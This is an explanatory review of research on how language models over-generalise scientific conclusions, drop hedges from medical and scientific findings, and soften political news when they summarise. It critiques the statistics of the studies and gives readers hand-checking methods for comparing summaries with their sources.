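The table shows the results for the 100 medical abstracts when the prompt asked only for a summary. It omits the older models' counts of individual texts because the paper gives those only for all 200 abstracts.

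| Model | Summaries with generalised conclusions | Abstracts broadened | Abstracts narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The abstracts themselves* | 20 | | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | | |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 |
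| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 |

The three Claude models stayed closest to the abstracts, and none differed from them significantly. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was twice that of the abstracts and only one summary below ChatGPT-4.5's. Peters and Chin-Yee list ChatGPT-4.5 among six models that did differ significantly, with a p-value of 0.047 against 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.) They had set a threshold of 0.025 for this analysis, and both p-values are above it. It seems more accurate to say that five models clearly over-generalised and that these two were borderline.

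The paper also concludes that newer models tended to do worse. In this table, only ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have higher rates than every older model. DeepSeek reached 87% only when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies, an instruction that raised the rates of most models. The trend is clearer within model families. Claude's rate rose from 19% to 31% and then 40%, and Llama's rose from 51% to 89%. The Llama comparison is the best controlled because the researchers ran both versions through a programming interface at the same temperature. They used the other newer models through their websites, where companies may add hidden instructions and settings.

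According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, language models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure, the most quoted from the study, is the overall rate for one model, Llama 3.3, with one prompt. The coders recorded how broad the conclusions were but did not check whether they were accurate.

### The comparison with expert summaries

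*NEJM Journal Watch* publishes experts' summaries of new medical research for clinicians. Peters and Chin-Yee collected its summaries of the 100 full-length articles and compared them with 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The models' summaries were more likely than the experts' to contain generalised conclusions (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

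The paper words this as "almost 5 times as likely", and Utrecht University uses similar wording. Most readers will take that to mean five times as often, but an odds ratio compares odds, not rates. The odds of an outcome are the cases where it happens divided by the cases where it doesn't. If $p_0$ is the rate in one group and $p_1$ the rate in the other, then

$$\text{Odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

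An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages behind it. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20% of the medical abstracts (odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25) and 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries (odds of 65 to 35, or about 1.86). The odds ratio is about 7.4, but 65% is only 3.25 times 20%.

The difference is larger for Llama 3.3. The paper describes Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. This can't be literally true, because if 20% of the medical abstracts contain them, summaries can contain them at most five times as often. Llama's rate of 89% is about 4.5 times the abstracts' rate.

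How to interpret the odds ratio of 4.85 depends on how often the experts generalised. If 10% of their summaries did, the ratio would imply a rate of 35% for the models, or 3.5 times the experts' rate. If the experts' rate were 30%, the models' would be 68%, or 2.25 times as high. These conversions are approximate because the published ratio comes from a regression that also adjusts for differences between articles.

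The single figure also averages over very different models. The paper's regression results convert to an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo run through the API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. GPT-4 Turbo produced four of the six sets of summaries, three of them through the ChatGPT website. The human comparison leaves out the Claude models, the family with the lowest rates.

### Is a broader sentence a mistake?

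Present-tense statements and generics are normal in scientific writing, so a model that writes "X reduces Y" is following common practice. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 had generalised conclusions, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals but only 20 of the medical ones. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists generalise automatically and often without enough evidence.

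The breakdown for the four older models strengthens this objection. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that moved from past to present tense equals the number that counted as over-generalised. With the plain request, for example, both numbers are 41 for GPT-4 Turbo. For these models, the measure was in effect whether the summary had changed tense, probably because generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations nearly always are.

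Some of those changes are very mild. One source text reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers and cancer deaths than no surgery in adults with obesity. DeepSeek kept the patients and the comparison but wrote that the surgery "is associated" with fewer of both, which counts as an over-generalisation. Another DeepSeek over-generalisation came from a trial of a procedure for patients with severely blocked leg arteries. The researchers concluded that the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully", but DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". This change matters much more, because a surgeon can perform a procedure successfully without it helping the patient.

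Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be justified, and that the public wants to know what a result means for them now. But they argue that when someone asks only for a summary, it should keep the scope of the original text. They also note that models broadened claims far more often than they narrowed them, which would be odd if the changes were just ordinary rewording.

Some models broaden claims much more often than they narrow them, but not all do. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the restricted medical abstracts and narrowed 15% of the generalised ones. Llama 3.3 broadened 89% and narrowed 10%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 17.5% and narrowed 15%, which looks much more like rewording in both directions. The narrowing figures are rough because there were only 20 generalised abstracts.

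Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, also objects to using abstracts as the baseline. Grawitch accepts that the models drifted from the wording of the abstracts, but argues that abstracts are an unusually cautious part of a paper. Discussion sections generalise much more freely, and readers expect a summary to include some of the same kind of interpretation. On this view, the study measures "textual fidelity" and can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

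Grawitch's point about abstracts is weaker than it looks. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full-length articles with the articles themselves and found an odds ratio of 6.72, so the result does not depend on using abstracts as the baseline. Abstracts also may not be especially cautious. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. This is some evidence against Grawitch for medicine, though researchers can state their main result carefully in the discussion and still speculate widely about what it means.

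Grawitch is right that the study didn't assess whether the broader claims were warranted, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge. Comparing a summary with the source's wording is a fair way to check whether it reports what the source claimed, but it can't show how many of the broader summaries would lead a reader to believe something false. That would require comparing each claim with the evidence behind it.

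The choice of human writers is also open to challenge. Specialists write *NEJM Journal Watch* for other specialists, and the researchers did not tell the models to write for that audience. Peters and Chin-Yee concede that other science communicators, such as university press officers, have more reason to hype results and may generalise more. The odds ratio of 4.85 therefore compares models with an unusually careful group of people, and it does not show that press releases are better than chatbot summaries.

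A later comparison with experts found no such gap, but it provides little evidence about whether summaries broaden claims. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 in November 2025 on 300-word summaries of a consensus statement about rehabilitation after knee injuries. A consensus statement on treatment consists largely of recommendations, so it contains few descriptions that a model could turn into recommendations.

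### How people read the broader claims

Ratings that Peters and colleagues collected from laypeople, scientists and models show that generics mean different things to different readers. A broader sentence does more harm if readers would have taken the original more narrowly. Peters and colleagues also tested this, using 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. They wrote each conclusion as a generic, in the past tense and with a hedge. Each participant saw every conclusion once, in one of the three forms.

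Across all participants, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a conclusion applies by 0.36 points on the five-point scale compared with generics, and hedges lowered them by 0.30. Laypeople rated past-tense conclusions only somewhat below generics, but the drop was 0.49 points larger for psychologists and 0.24 points larger for biomedical researchers. The past tense lowered ChatGPT-5's and DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings even less than laypeople's, if at all.

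*Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found no difference between generic and past-tense headlines in how widely readers thought they applied. Readers rated generic headlines only slightly more general than headlines containing "some". The study concludes that writers who want to convey limits have to state them explicitly.

Many lay readers would have read the original broadly too, so a change of tense alone probably misleads the public less than you would expect from the 2025 rates. It misleads specialists more, because they do treat the past tense as a limit. Putting a summary back into the past tense therefore won't help lay readers much. They still need to be told who was studied, as in "The drug lowered blood pressure in women over 60".

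The evidence on readers is also limited, because participants in the study by Peters and colleagues saw each conclusion without the surrounding article, and all came from Western countries. Their ratings may partly measure how broad a sentence sounds rather than what a reader would believe about the treatment. Some of the models' high ratings may be justified. DeepSeek often cited established findings to support its ratings, and a result confirmed by many studies does apply more widely than one trial can show. But a summary of one trial should not imply that the trial itself showed this wider applicability.

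### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 test on models released in 2026. The closest to a repeat on later models is an informal check by Grawitch, who gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the study's three prompts and the paper itself. The models did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalisation. Grawitch calls the check anecdotal, and the paper's many warnings about over-generalisation may have made the models less likely to over-generalise.

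The best evidence on current models comes from a different task, in which AI agents search many documents and then write long reports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies these reports with a method that comes close to testing whether a claim is warranted. One agent searches the cited documents for evidence that supports a claim, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model judge then scores the claim from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the claim is materially misleading.

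On one set of research questions, the share of claims scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Over-generalisation, which the researchers call scope expansion, was a recurring pattern. For example, one report claimed that models built on self-attention, a common design, need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. The evidence showed advantages only in particular comparisons, and such models often have at least as many parameters as competing models.

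These percentages may be too high, because a person who scored a sample of the claims gave 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had scored 3 or more. The agents also opened few of the documents they cited (19% for Luna and 2% for Sonnet 5) and relied on search results for the rest. Giving Sonnet 5 the full documents reduced its share of misleading claims only from 61% to 51%, so missing text does not fully explain the misleading claims.

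The Claude models overstated more often than the two GPT-5.6 models here. The ranking was the reverse in March 2025, when Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising science. Writing a report from many documents is harder than summarising one abstract, so this result doesn't show that the ranking for summaries has changed, but it does make the 2025 ranking a poor reason to choose a model now.

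In a smaller test, *Faithful by Design* (2026) had one annotator score clinical-trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six kinds of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and results were broadly similar across the three models. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily a broader version of one in the source, so this score can't be compared with the 2025 rates. It does suggest that summaries of trials are still worth checking.

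### A check by hand

A reader with the source to hand can check each conclusion in a summary by asking four questions: who, how many, when, and compared with what? Here they are for the blood-clot trial:

| Question | Source text | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Patients having a hip or knee operation for osteoarthritis | Patients having these operations | Slightly broader |
| How many? | "Significantly higher rate" | "More effective" | No figure in either |
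| When? | Within 90 days, in the past tense | No limit, in the present tense | Broader |
| Compared with what? | Aspirin against enoxaparin | Aspirin against enoxaparin | Kept |

The summary keeps the comparison, which is the main point of the trial. Whether the other changes matter depends on the reader. A surgeon choosing a drug for a patient with a broken hip needs to know that the trial covered only patients with osteoarthritis. The omission of the 90-day period matters to anyone worried about clots that form later. The lack of a figure is a reason to check the article, because "significantly higher" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation and could describe a very small difference.

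The questions also work outside medicine. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a financial text reporting that the use of digital advice tools rose by 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter. A summary might report only that the use of digital advice rose by 12%. A reader who checks only the numbers will miss the problem, because the number is correct but the claim now seems to cover all clients in all regions.

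Correct numbers are a poor sign that a claim's scope is right. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports a human audit of five research papers written by AI systems, which found one wrong number among 618, but five sentences among 179 that claimed more than the experiments had tested. Such sentences read like fair summaries, so they are easy to miss without checking them against the experiments.

The four questions do not cover cases where a summary turns a description into a recommendation. To find these, the reader can look for words such as "should", "recommended" and "treatment option", then check whether the researchers gave that advice in the source. If they didn't, the model added it. When time is short, it makes sense to check recommendations first, then missing groups and comparisons, and changes of tense last unless the summary is for specialists.

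## Checking whether hedges have been dropped

A summary can pass all four scope questions and still mislead, because none of them covers how certain a claim is. For example, Qwen3 8B's paraphrase of the radiology report would pass, although it presented a chronic lung disease as the cause when the report gave it as one possible explanation.

Not every such change involves a missing "may". These rewrites come from the tests by Belem and colleagues:

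| Source text | Model's rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in antibiotic decisions | The decision "is heavily influenced" by colleagues | More certain, hedge dropped |
| "We show" that a single meal had a lasting impact | "Our analysis proves" it | More certain, stronger verb |
| The heart "appears top normal in size" (at the upper end of normal) | "The heart is a normal size" | More certain, detail lost too |
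| Longer exercise sessions are "recommended" | "It is suggested that" people exercise for longer | Less certain, weaker verb |

A search for hedge words would miss the second row, which has no hedge to drop. The last row is a reminder to check also for claims that the summary makes less firmly than the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) addresses this in its instructions for grading summaries of documents that may contain false or controversial claims. Under these instructions, a summary may leave out peripheral details, such as the number of researchers, and still count as faithful. But if the document says that a study "confirmed" something, the summary has to be equally firm.

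A model summarising a radiology report should keep the word "possibly", because it can't tell from the text alone whether the word reflects uncertainty in the scan or the radiologist's fear of being wrong. *The rules of actionable reporting*, a guide for radiologists, advises against hedging, by which it means "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". Removing a purely defensive "possibly" might therefore improve the report, but the guide also notes that most imaging studies, if not all, involve real uncertainty.

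### Measuring the change

Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, marked up expressions of uncertainty in news articles, blogs and GPT-4's summaries of them, to see how much of the uncertainty carried over. Belem and colleagues reduce the question to a single difference. Let $c(x)$ be the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, from 0 to 1. If $x_o$ is the original and $x_M$ the model's rewrite, the change is

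$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

A positive $\delta$ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the original, and a negative one that it sounds less certain. *Certainty distortion* (CD) is the share of texts in which $\delta$ is not zero, and it splits into upward and downward shifts:

$$\text{CD} = \text{CD}_{\uparrow} + \text{CD}_{\downarrow}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{CD}_{\uparrow}}{\text{CD}_{\downarrow}}$$

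Suppose a model rewrites 100 sentences, making 30 more certain and 15 less certain. Distortion is 45%, and the ratio $R$ of more certain to less certain sentences is 2. Subtracting the 15 from the 30 gives a net figure of +15, which leaves out 30 of the 45 changes because 15 in each direction cancel out. The overall count of generalised conclusions in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee has the same weakness.

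### The blind comparison

There is no direct way to measure $c(x)$, and scoring each text on its own worked badly. One trained classifier gave a certainty score of 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, do a blind side-by-side comparison of the two texts. It wrote out its reasoning about the signs of certainty in each text, then chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No clear difference" to "Clearly B".

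If the judge chose the same text in both orders but answered "clearly" in one and "slightly" in the other, the researchers kept "slightly". The current version of the paper labels pairs with opposite answers as inconsistent and reports them separately, not as ties. These pairs made up 7% to 13% of the paraphrases of scientific findings, depending on the model, and 10% to 18% of the news rewrites.

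Belem and colleagues tested an earlier version of the judge's instructions on pairs with a known answer. The judge picked the right direction for 99 of 100 rewrites that were less certain than the original and 91 of 100 that were more certain. On 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it rated 62 as ties, gave inconsistent answers on 25, and wrongly reported 9 increases and 4 decreases in certainty. If the final version makes similar mistakes, it would count about 13% of rewrites with unchanged certainty as distorted, so a measured rate of 12% might be mostly noise.

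The 129 people who rated the same kind of pairs agreed only weakly with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average of their ratings is still usable, because much of the individual disagreement should average out. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, by Belém, Kelly and colleagues, notes that earlier research found that people agree as a population on roughly what probability a word such as "probably" stands for.

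With agreement this weak, the judge's label for any one pair is poor evidence about that pair. The rates for a whole set are more trustworthy, but errors can still skew them. Suppose that in the 100 rewrites, the judge wrongly marked ten unchanged sentences as more certain and another ten as less certain. The real changes would be 20 up and 5 down, so distortion would be 25% instead of 45% and the ratio of increases to decreases would be 4 instead of 2, while the net figure would stay at +15. Such errors exaggerate how often models change certainty and understate how strongly the changes favour one direction. This assumes that errors are equally common in both directions, and 9 false increases and 4 false decreases are too few to tell.

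Most of the shifts the judge found were also slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only "clearly" shifted texts, distortion in news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, although the rule of keeping the milder answer lowers those figures. Four of the five models still tended to increase certainty, with ratios of 1.4 to 1.8.

A different evaluator, a small classifier trained on experts' certainty labels, measured distortion in news rewriting at 29% to 42% for the same five models, compared with 44% to 75% using GPT-5.4 mini. The classifier often misses increases in certainty, so its figures may be too low. Comparisons between tasks and between types of text are safer to rely on than any single percentage, because both evaluators found more distortion in news rewriting than in paraphrasing, and more in scientific findings than in radiology sentences.

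### Single sentences

The main tests, from March to May 2026, used 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Belem and colleagues chose half of the X-ray sentences for sounding uncertain, so the rates for X-ray sentences don't describe a typical report. The models paraphrased every finding and X-ray sentence. They also rewrote each finding as a New York Times journalist might, and each X-ray sentence in plainer language.

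The table gives distortion in per cent, then the ratio of upward to downward shifts:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
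| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Qwen, Claude and Gemini raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both science and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on science sentences. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

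Summaries could lean towards certainty partly because a heavily hedged sentence has a lot of room to become more certain and little to become less so. To test this, Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. In science, every model except Llama made 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences more certain, but made only 10% to 35% of the most certain ones less certain. The two ranges should be about the same if room to change were the whole explanation.

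One sentence about wound healing shows why news rewriting does worse than paraphrasing. The original begins "These studies provide evidence that" growth factors can bring about regeneration after an amputation. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence". Claude, Gemini and Qwen wrote that researchers or scientists "have discovered" this, and Llama wrote that they "have found" this. "Have discovered" and "have found" are common in the openings of science news stories, and both present evidence for a claim as an established result.

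Shortening also plays a part, since a phrase such as "the evidence suggests" is easy to cut. But it can't be the whole cause, because several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. The problem also persisted at a temperature of 0, and the models' beliefs about the claims didn't predict the shifts in certainty.

### Larger models

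All but one of the models in that table are small or cheap versions, and Llama 3.3 is an old one. Belem and colleagues also ran larger models from three of the families on news rewriting and X-ray paraphrasing. The paper gives total distortion and upward shifts, and subtracting one from the other gives the downward shifts. All figures are in per cent:

| Model | News, total | News, more certain | News, less certain | X-ray paraphrase, total |
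|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5 | 15.1 | 24.4 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 29.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 | 18.6 |

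Larger Claude models distorted news rewrites less, almost entirely because they raised the certainty of fewer sentences. GPT-5.4 and its nano version had similar distortion totals, but GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. The usual warning that models inflate certainty would therefore have been wrong for GPT-5.4 on this task, though it held for X-ray sentences, where increases in certainty made up 16.2 of GPT-5.4's 19.0 points.

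A GPT model made all of these judgements, and it might have favoured its own family. The small classifier, which has no tie to that family, also gave the GPT models the lowest rates for news rewriting. Newer models have since replaced those in the table, and their tendency can't safely be assumed after the reversal within the GPT family.

### The comparison with science journalists

People also change the certainty of findings. For *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), experts labelled 1,600 pairs, each containing a statement from a paper and a report of it in the news or on Twitter. The reports often changed the finding even when the content matched well, and tweets did so more than news.

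Belem and colleagues ran their judge on human-written news sentences paired with the scientific findings from their test. The judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites. The researchers call this a magnitude check, not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't establish that models are two to three times as bad as journalists. The journalists may have known more about the research and had editorial aims of their own, whereas the models had only one sentence and an instruction to write like a journalist.

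The choice of pairs may also make the journalists look better. The set includes a finding only if raters gave its news version at least 4 out of 5 for reporting the same finding. Journalists' freer rewrites were therefore less likely to be included, while the models' freer rewrites all counted. The 23.9% isn't split by direction either, so we can't tell from it whether the journalists leaned towards certainty. A fair test would give people and models the same finding and instructions, but nobody has run one on these data.

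A reader who asks for a rewrite of a finding wants to know how sure the researchers were. A model that changes this is unfaithful, even if it does so no more often than journalists do.

### Whole documents

People rarely ask a model to summarise a single sentence, so Belem and colleagues also gave longer texts to the five models from the main tests. The models had to paraphrase 500 abstracts or summarise each in one sentence, and to paraphrase or simplify the complete findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The researchers chose abstracts from 2020 so that the text would be written by people rather than chatbots. Because a summary can drop or merge claims, the judge first had to match the claims that appeared in both texts, then compare their certainty.

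For the abstracts, 15.0% to 24.8% of matched claims changed in certainty, mostly towards more certainty. The paper gives ratios of increases to decreases from 3.1 to 12.3, but the highest, for Llama 3.3, looks like a misprint. Llama changed certainty in 15.8% of claims and raised it in 12.3%, so it lowered it in 3.5%, a ratio of about 3.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did have high ratios, of around 11. The published rates combine paraphrases with one-sentence summaries, so they don't show how often summaries alone change certainty.

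For the X-ray reports, 2.0% to 5.0% of sentences changed. Most sentences in a findings section are plain observations with no hedge to lose, which probably explains much of the drop from the single-sentence rates. Even at these lower rates, if changes in different sentences were independent, a six-sentence report would have between a one in nine and a one in four chance of containing at least one changed sentence.

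These results have weaker support than the single-sentence ones because no outside raters checked the judge's output on whole documents. The researchers tested the medical version on artificial rewrites of sentences from 20 reports, but they also used those rewrites to improve its instructions. The version for abstracts has had no comparable test.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested summaries of clinical documents more directly and got much worse results. They used a rule-based program to identify 9,184 medical findings in 1,200 discharge notes, radiology reports and pathology reports, each attached to a phrase such as "no evidence of", "likely", "possible", "unclear" or "rule out". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B then wrote handover summaries for the next clinician, all at a temperature of 0.

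The summaries kept 50% to 55% of the findings. Of the findings they kept, only 43% to 46% had the same level of certainty as the source, while 38% to 42% had become definite statements and about 2% had become more hedged. When the models rewrote the documents for patients, they turned 43% to 45% of the findings they kept into definite statements. This is a serious problem because a patient usually can't check whether "you have pneumonia" was originally "possible pneumonia".

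The figure of roughly two in five is probably too high. Over a third of the source phrases are plain negations such as "no" or "denies", which are not hedges. The scoring also matches text by rules, and if it looks for the same listed phrases in the summary, it would miss an unlisted hedge such as "there is a chance of". Two of the researchers checked a sample of the phrases and findings that the program had extracted from the source documents, and judged 82% correct.

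Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both studies, and its results show how much the method matters. Du and colleagues found that it made 42% of surviving findings definite. Belem and colleagues found that it raised the certainty of 16% of single X-ray sentences and 2.8% of sentences in whole findings sections. The 42% is a share of only the findings with a marked phrase, while the 2.8% is a share of all sentences, hedged or not. A percentage for dropped hedges therefore means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of.

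General quality scores don't reveal the problem. Du and colleagues also computed BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, for the same outputs. The scores ranged only from 82% to 85%, even though more than half of the surviving findings had the wrong level of certainty. "Possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" are very similar texts, but the difference may affect whether a patient gets antibiotics.

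### Checking hedges by hand

Without a model judge, a reader can start with the claims in the summary that somebody would act on, find each one in the source, and compare the words that carry the certainty. These include verbs ("shows" against "suggests") and phrases such as "cannot exclude", as well as "may" and "possibly". For medical texts, the five levels that Du and colleagues use make a practical scale:

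- ruled out
- probable
- possible
- undetermined
- only something to test for

"Likely pneumonia" is a fair summary of "probable pneumonia" because both express the same level of certainty. Shortening it to "pneumonia" removes the hedge and turns a possibility into a diagnosis. Differences within a level, such as "may" and "could", are rarely worth correcting because people agree so little about them.

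A chatbot can help to find hedges, but its answers need checking. Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short passages, one at a time, and asked for the level of certainty in each. It was right 78% of the time. It was most reliable on findings that the text ruled out and least reliable on "possible" findings, which are the most worth checking.

Comparing a summary with its source also won't reveal a hedge that was dropped from the source itself. In *SciZoom* (2026), a study of machine-learning papers, hedges in abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after LLMs came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed level. The timing is consistent with authors using LLMs to polish their abstracts, but doesn't prove that this caused the drop. A surprisingly firm claim in a recent abstract is worth checking against the paper's results section.

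## Checking whether the source has been softened

There is evidence that language models soften angry political news when they summarise it, but the evidence for other kinds of text is more mixed.

### Political news in three browsers

The largest test is the July 2026 audit by Xia and colleagues, in which the browsers Chrome, Edge and Comet each summarised the same 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. The 41,331 summaries had an average faithfulness of 82.8%. The researchers started a new conversation for every article so that a user's earlier messages could not slant the result.

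GPT-5.2 rated the articles and the summaries for political slant, stance towards each party, anger and fear, and a smaller classifier rated negativity. Averaged over the browsers, the results were:

| Measure | Articles with it that got a more neutral summary | Articles without it whose summary added it |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right slant | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Stance for or against a party | 33.0% | Under 5% |
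| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The paper's main figure for added slant is 2.6%, which appears to be the average of shifts to the left and to the right. Of the neutral articles, 94.7% got neutral summaries, so 5.3% gained a slant.

Anger fell the most. Strong anger appeared in 791 of the articles, but in only 249 of Comet's summaries, 118 of Chrome's and 37 of Edge's. Political slant changed less. About two-thirds of slanted articles got summaries that were no more neutral than the originals, so "inoffensive" is too strong a word for the browsers' summaries.

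The gap between the two percentages is smallest for fear, but they apply to groups of very different sizes. Nearly 10,700 articles expressed some fear and only about 3,100 expressed none. On average across the browsers, roughly 2,270 articles lost some fear when summarised and 360 went from none to some. Xia and colleagues read 70 of the articles that gained fear in all three browsers and found that the usual cause was condensed claims and weaker hedging. One MSNBC article had 20 paragraphs on the "DOGE dividend checks", a proposed payment to taxpayers, with detailed sums and quotes from both sides. The summaries opened with the flat statement that the payments were almost certainly not going to happen.

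GPT-5.2's labels matched a human rater's 80% of the time for anger and 74% for fear, in a check of only 25 articles and their summaries. Random errors might explain much of the added fear, but can't explain a gap as large as the one for anger. A bigger limitation is that the audit included no human summaries. The browser summaries are calmer than the articles, but a person's might be just as calm. If an article expresses anger in one paragraph out of thirty, a careful editor with 200 words to fill might leave that paragraph out too.

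### Differences between browsers and parties

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a summary has kept the force of its source. Edge's summaries toned down anger in 73% of the articles that expressed it, compared with 53% for Chrome and 42% for Comet. Yet Edge was also the most accurate browser, with 88.3% of sentences supported, compared with 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome.

The browsers also treated the two parties differently. The table gives the percentage of articles with each stance that got a more neutral summary:

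| Article's stance | Average | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | 34.9 | 37 | 38 | 30 |
| Against Democrats | 33.3 | 37 | 33 | 30 |
| For Republicans | 41.2 | 53 | 40 | 31 |
| Against Republicans | 22.6 | 24 | 24 | 20 |

In all three browsers, summaries kept criticism of Republicans more often than criticism of Democrats. Differences between the articles may explain part of this apparent political bias. Xia and colleagues read 20 articles with their summaries and found that praise mostly came through favourable framing and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses, while criticism was more often the article's main subject. Articles hostile to Republicans tended to be about little else, whereas hostility to Democrats was often a side theme in articles that favoured Republicans.

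That explanation works less well for Edge, which summarised the same articles as the other two. Edge made 53% of right-leaning articles more neutral but only 34% of left-leaning ones, a difference that Chrome and Comet did not show. Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may have a real bias, though they can't see the instructions Microsoft gives the model.

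### Less bias or less information?

Xia and colleagues count a calmer, less partisan summary as a desirable change. They cite research that links partisan news to hostility between parties, and negative news to lower well-being and to people giving up on news. They also present the opposing argument that a journalist's tone and emphasis can show how urgent or important an event is, so a summary without them is further from what the journalist meant.

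The audit measured only texts, so it can't show that readers benefit. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that softer wording helps much. It found that rewriting partisan news with a language model could make readers more receptive across party lines, but only when the rewrite addressed the ideological framing rather than just softening the language. The models' predictions of how well their rewrites would work were also too high.

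Whether softening is an improvement depends on why someone is reading. A person who wants to know what Congress did yesterday loses little if the summary drops a columnist's scorn. But a person who has to answer the column needs to know what it argued. A summary can serve both of them, because it is possible to describe an angry accusation calmly and still state who accused whom of what. Suppose a column (invented here) contains this:

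> For three years the mayor lied to parents about the lead in Hill Street School's water. She disgusts me, and she should resign.

Four possible summaries treat the accusation very differently:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| The columnist accuses the mayor of lying to parents for three years about lead in a school's water, and wants her to resign. | Calm, accusation kept |
| The columnist criticises the mayor over lead in a school's water. | No lie, no call to resign |
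| The column raises concerns about water quality in schools. | No accused person either |
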